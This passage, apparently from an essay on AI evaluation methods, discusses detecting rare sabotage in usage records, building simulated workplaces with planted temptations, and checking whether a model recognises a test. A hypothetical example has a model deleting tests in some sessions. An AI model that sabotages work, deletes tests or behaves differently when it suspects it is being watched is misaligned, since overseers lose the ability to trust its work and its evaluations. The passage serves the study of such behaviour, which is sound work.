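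Ordinary records are also a poor way to study rare events. If a researcher examines 10,000 sessions and finds no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a million sessions a day, that rate would mean up to about 300 acts of sabotage daily. Nobody would want to wait for enough cases of the most serious harms to appear in the records.

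She could instead build a realistic workplace and plant a temptation in it, much as alcohol researchers built simulated bars. This lets her study rare situations safely, but it brings back the risk that the model will recognize the test, since invented emails and files may contain details that real ones don't. If she publishes the workplace, later models may also be trained on descriptions of it. Even using real work may not avoid the problem, because a model might treat any conversation as a possible test.

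She can use both kinds of evidence to check whether the model recognises the simulation. With the users' permission, she could take real requests from the records and give them to the model again inside her simulated workplace. Suppose it deleted tests in 6 per cent of the original sessions but only 1 per cent of the repeated ones. The model may have recognised the simulation, or the simulation may lack something that led to the deletions, such as a long history of failed attempts. If adding that history raises the rate to 6 per cent, recognition is probably not the main explanation.
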